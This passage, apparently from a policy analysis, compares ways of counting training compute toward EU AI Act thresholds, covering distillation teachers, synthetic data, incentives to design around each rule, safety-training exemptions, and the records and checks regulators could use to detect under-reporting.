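Under the contribution test, counting a teacher's own teachers adds relatively little compute, because older models are usually much smaller. Erben and colleagues estimate that training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. If the example's teacher had learned from a model a year older with a quarter of its compute, and each earlier teacher had also used a quarter of its student's compute, all the earlier models together would add at most a third of the teacher's 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The project's total would rise from 5.45 × 10^25 to about 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP, an increase of 22 percent. A regulator could stop counting after the first teacher, and the omitted compute would be within the EU's margin of error.

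That argument fails if a company distills from an older model that was larger than its successor, and it doesn't address students with many teachers. A student that learned a little from each of 17 models has 17 direct teachers. Counting them all in full would give a small model a very large total, but counting none would miss cases where one teacher supplied most of the data. This is another reason to set a minimum amount of distillation below which a teacher doesn't count.

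The adjustment that Pistillo and Villalobos propose for distilled models avoids the chain altogether, at the price of one assumed factor for every student.

The weight-update test avoids most of this because it only follows weights. A checkpoint may start from an older checkpoint, so there is still a chain to trace, but each model's developer usually knows which weights it loaded. The payment test counts only what the company itself spent, so replacing the example's own checkpoint with a free one would lower the total by $6 million.

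### What each test rewards

Erben and colleagues warn that any definition gives developers a reason to design around it. Under the weight-update test, developers would move work out of the run that counts. This can happen without any intent to mislead. *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026), for example, proposes improving a teacher with reinforcement learning before the student learns from it. Training the student this way took 16.4 GPU-hours to reach its best saved version, compared with 36.9 for one rival method. The paper explains that this figure leaves out the stages that prepared the teacher. A regulator who saw only the student's figure would conclude that the new method needs less than half the compute, even though some of the work was moved to preparing the teacher.

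The contribution test removes that incentive and creates others. A developer near the threshold would have a reason to keep more of its synthetic data, even if the data got worse, and to avoid merging models. Erben and colleagues point out that merging adds together the models' compute but not their abilities, so an inclusive rule could discourage a technique that is already common.

The proposals disagree most directly about safety training. *Practical Principles* would leave out work done only to reduce risks to society, so that a developer isn't pushed over a threshold by making its model safer. Erben and colleagues advise against such an exemption, because it is often hard to tell safety techniques from ones that improve capabilities, and some do both. Their objection is stronger while safety training is a small part of the total, because an exemption that lowers a developer's total by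 1 percent isn't worth the arguments over what qualifies.

The harm from an overcount depends on what crossing the threshold triggers. If it triggered only notification and testing, as Heim and Koessler want, counting too much would lead to a few unnecessary tests, while counting too little could leave a capable model unexamined. In the EU, the heavier duties apply from the start, so the developer of a small student model with a large inherited total would bear real costs before anyone had tested the model.

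### Records an outsider could check

Erben and colleagues list what a provider should keep: cluster specifications for each phase, utilisation rates, training time, the model's architecture, and the method and assumptions behind the estimate. These cover the weights well. Upstream compute needs some further records:

| Amount | Records | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Final run | Job records, model configuration, token counts | Whether the architecture and hardware estimates roughly agree |
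| Base checkpoint | Job records of the earlier run; a hash (a short code computed from a file) of the saved weights | Whether the final run loaded the file that the earlier run produced |
| Synthetic data | Generation logs with the model used and all tokens read, written and discarded; invoices for bought text | Whether the tokens match the chip-hours or the bill |
| Teacher | The same records as for the final run, or a statement from the seller | Whether the teacher's own compute is above a threshold |

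*It's All Training* shows that much of this is possible at a small scale. The developers collected records of every job connected with the project, including development runs, from SLURM, a program that schedules work on shared computers. The jobs used 16,044 hours on H100 chips, including 10,804 for generation and 4,936 for training. Making the final dataset took 6,145 of the generation hours, and the rest went to exploratory work. A reader can therefore separate what the Commission would count from what it would treat as experiments, although some of the exploratory work might count as discarded data. Because the developers released the dataset, a company that trains on it today could leave the compute used to generate it out of the EU total.

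The records still have gaps. The developers didn't track utilisation for every job and assumed 20 percent, which gave about 4.4 × 10^21 FLOP for the final dataset. Assuming 10 percent would halve that. They also used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to write training examples for the helper models. They list the calls and the 23.5 million output tokens but don't include them in the GPU-hours.

Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator treat a more than tenfold mismatch between the two estimates as evidence of non-compliance, since honest estimates can differ by up to a factor of two. That test would miss a company that dishonestly left out its synthetic data. In the example, the omission lowers the total from 1.85 × 10^25 to 1.05 × 10^25, a factor of 1.8. Chip-hours or energy records would show a larger gap, about fourfold, because generation uses chips inefficiently, but that is still below the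 tenfold threshold.

Cloud companies' usage records would be better evidence of training than of generation. One sign of a large training run is tens of thousands of chips with very fast connections between them. Generating text doesn't need those connections, so a developer can spread the work over many smaller groups of chips, where it looks much like answering customers' questions. The only clear evidence would be the developer's own generation logs. Erben and colleagues add that about 75 percent of data centres are outside Europe and that the EU's legal power to demand usage records is unclear. They suggest letting providers volunteer the records as proof of compliance. That wouldn't work for a developer that owns its data centres, because no independent company holds the records.

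Two other checks don't depend on the company's own logs. A regulator could look for models that perform unusually well for their reported compute and ask why. A student model with a strong teacher should stand out this way, although so would a model with a better training method. An engineer who ran the generation jobs could also tell the AI Office about nine trillion discarded tokens that the company never reported. The AI Act already extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of it.
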